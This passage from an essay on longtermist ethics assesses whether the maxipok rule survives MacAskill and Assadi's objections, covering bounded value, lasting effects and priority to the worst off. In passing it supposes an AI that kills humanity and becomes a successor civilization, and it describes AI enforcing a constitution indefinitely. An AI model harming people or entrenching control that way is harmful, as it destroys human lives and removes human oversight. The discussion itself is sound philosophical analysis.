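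*Beyond Maxipok* accepts much of the convergence argument. A great future depends on many correct decisions, which nobody would get right by luck, so it almost certainly needs a good process for making them. Such a process would get nearly everything right. But the essay concludes that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, and that we should also try to reach "good reflective governance", in which society keeps examining and correcting its aims. A defender could include this in maxipok by counting a permanently mediocre future as an existential catastrophe. That makes the rule easier to defend but harder to use, because the donor must predict much more than whether humanity survives.

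The next defense is that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion happy, free people on a healthy Earth might already be close to the best possible future, in which case making the future larger or richer would add little. Suppose the value of the universe is *N*/(*N* + 10¹²), where *N* is the number of good lives in it. With 10¹⁴ future lives and no others, the value is 0.990, and losing 5 percent of those lives lowers it by only 0.0005. A world government would then be worth having if it reduced the number of future lives by 5 percent but removed a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

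MacAskill and Assadi object that this result depends on who else exists. It's strange for a decision about bioweapons to depend on aliens we will never meet. If other planets already contained 10²⁰ good lives, the universe's value would be so close to the limit that humanity could add only a tiny amount. Over that small range the curve is almost straight, so losing 5 percent of our future lives would remove about 5 percent of the value we could add, and the world government would again be the worse choice.

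They also doubt that badness has a limit, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. Terrible futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are instead of clustering, and even a tiny chance of the worst ones could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that vast numbers of lives not worth living are unlikely unless someone creates suffering as a threat, because people could choose to end such lives. But this assumes that victims can escape, which prisoners and farm animals usually can't do.

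The last defense holds that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a civilization would either choose that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In its favor, they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Against it, few of us would give up ten guaranteed years as good as our best moments for a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. This suggests we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than our own best, though we may just be unable to imagine it.

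Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that choose the best use hold 30 percent of the stars, the future will have about 30 percent of its possible value, which is in neither cluster. According to another comment on *Against Maxipok*, however, the good and bad groups would average out if there were vast numbers of independent ones. Most futures would then have similar value, and surviving until the division would matter most. This is a good reply if the groups are independent, but it is weaker if they all inherit the same laws or AI systems, because an early mistake would then affect every group.

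MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should assign some probability to outcomes in the middle. I think this is enough to reject the strong version. On a weaker version, most lasting changes for the worse would destroy over 90 percent of the future's value. That version is harder to dismiss, and it would make maxipok right fairly often.

### If only catastrophes have lasting effects

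Maxipok could also be right without Dichotomy if the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade with time. Empires fall and constitutions change, so perhaps a bad world government would eventually end too. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against backups. They add that groups that settle other star systems might hold them permanently, since the distances favor defenders. They think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. That judgement is about technology nobody has built, but permanence would matter even if it weren't very likely.

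They also point out that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be narrower than maxipok. That rule would be to maximize the chance that some civilization descended from ours survives, and an AI that killed us might count as such a civilization. The AI grant could then score zero, even though it is meant to prevent 8 billion deaths.

Some longtermists seem to be moving away from a focus on extinction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) says they pay more attention to other risks from AI than they did a decade ago. Possible reasons include more promising work on alignment and worries about American government. But Hutchinson thinks social influences may explain part of the shift, so it is weak evidence about which risks matter most.

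### Passing the mark in misery

Someone who gives priority to the worst off has a different complaint, that Bostrom's threshold doesn't measure how long poverty lasts. About a tenth of humanity lives in extreme poverty today, yet the world hasn't suffered an existential catastrophe. A future in which poverty ended after another thousand years would meet the threshold just as surely as one in which it ended next year.

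MacAskill and Assadi's formula doesn't address this complaint. Suppose everyone would have a welfare of 100 without the world government. The 5 percent loss it causes could leave everyone at 95, or it could leave most people at 100 and one in twenty, perhaps the dissidents, at zero. If value is total welfare, the trajectory impact is the same in both cases, but a Rawlsian would think the second outcome far worse.

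A defender of maxipok can say that enough permanent misery would be an existential catastrophe, as a dictatorship over everyone would be. But leaving a tenth of people poor forever probably wouldn't count as a drastic loss of humanity's potential if the other nine tenths flourished. The defender can also say that civilization can end poverty later only if it survives. That is true, and it matters to people who might be poor in 2100, but it doesn't help a child who dies of malaria this year. Someone who thinks justice means justifying a choice to each person separately won't accept that later people's gains make up for the child's death.

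The best answer is that Bostrom offered maxipok only for the part of our concern that is impartial and impersonal. A donor can follow it for that part and still owe something to people in danger now. But maxipok doesn't determine how to divide the $10 million between the two.

The donor could also raise the threshold to reflect concern for the worst off, so that an outcome is OK only if nobody lives in misery. In a long future somebody will almost certainly be miserable, so hardly any outcome would qualify and the AI grant's score would fall close to zero. Allowing 1 percent of people to be miserable would avoid this, but with 10¹⁴ people still to come, a future with a trillion miserable lives would then count as OK.
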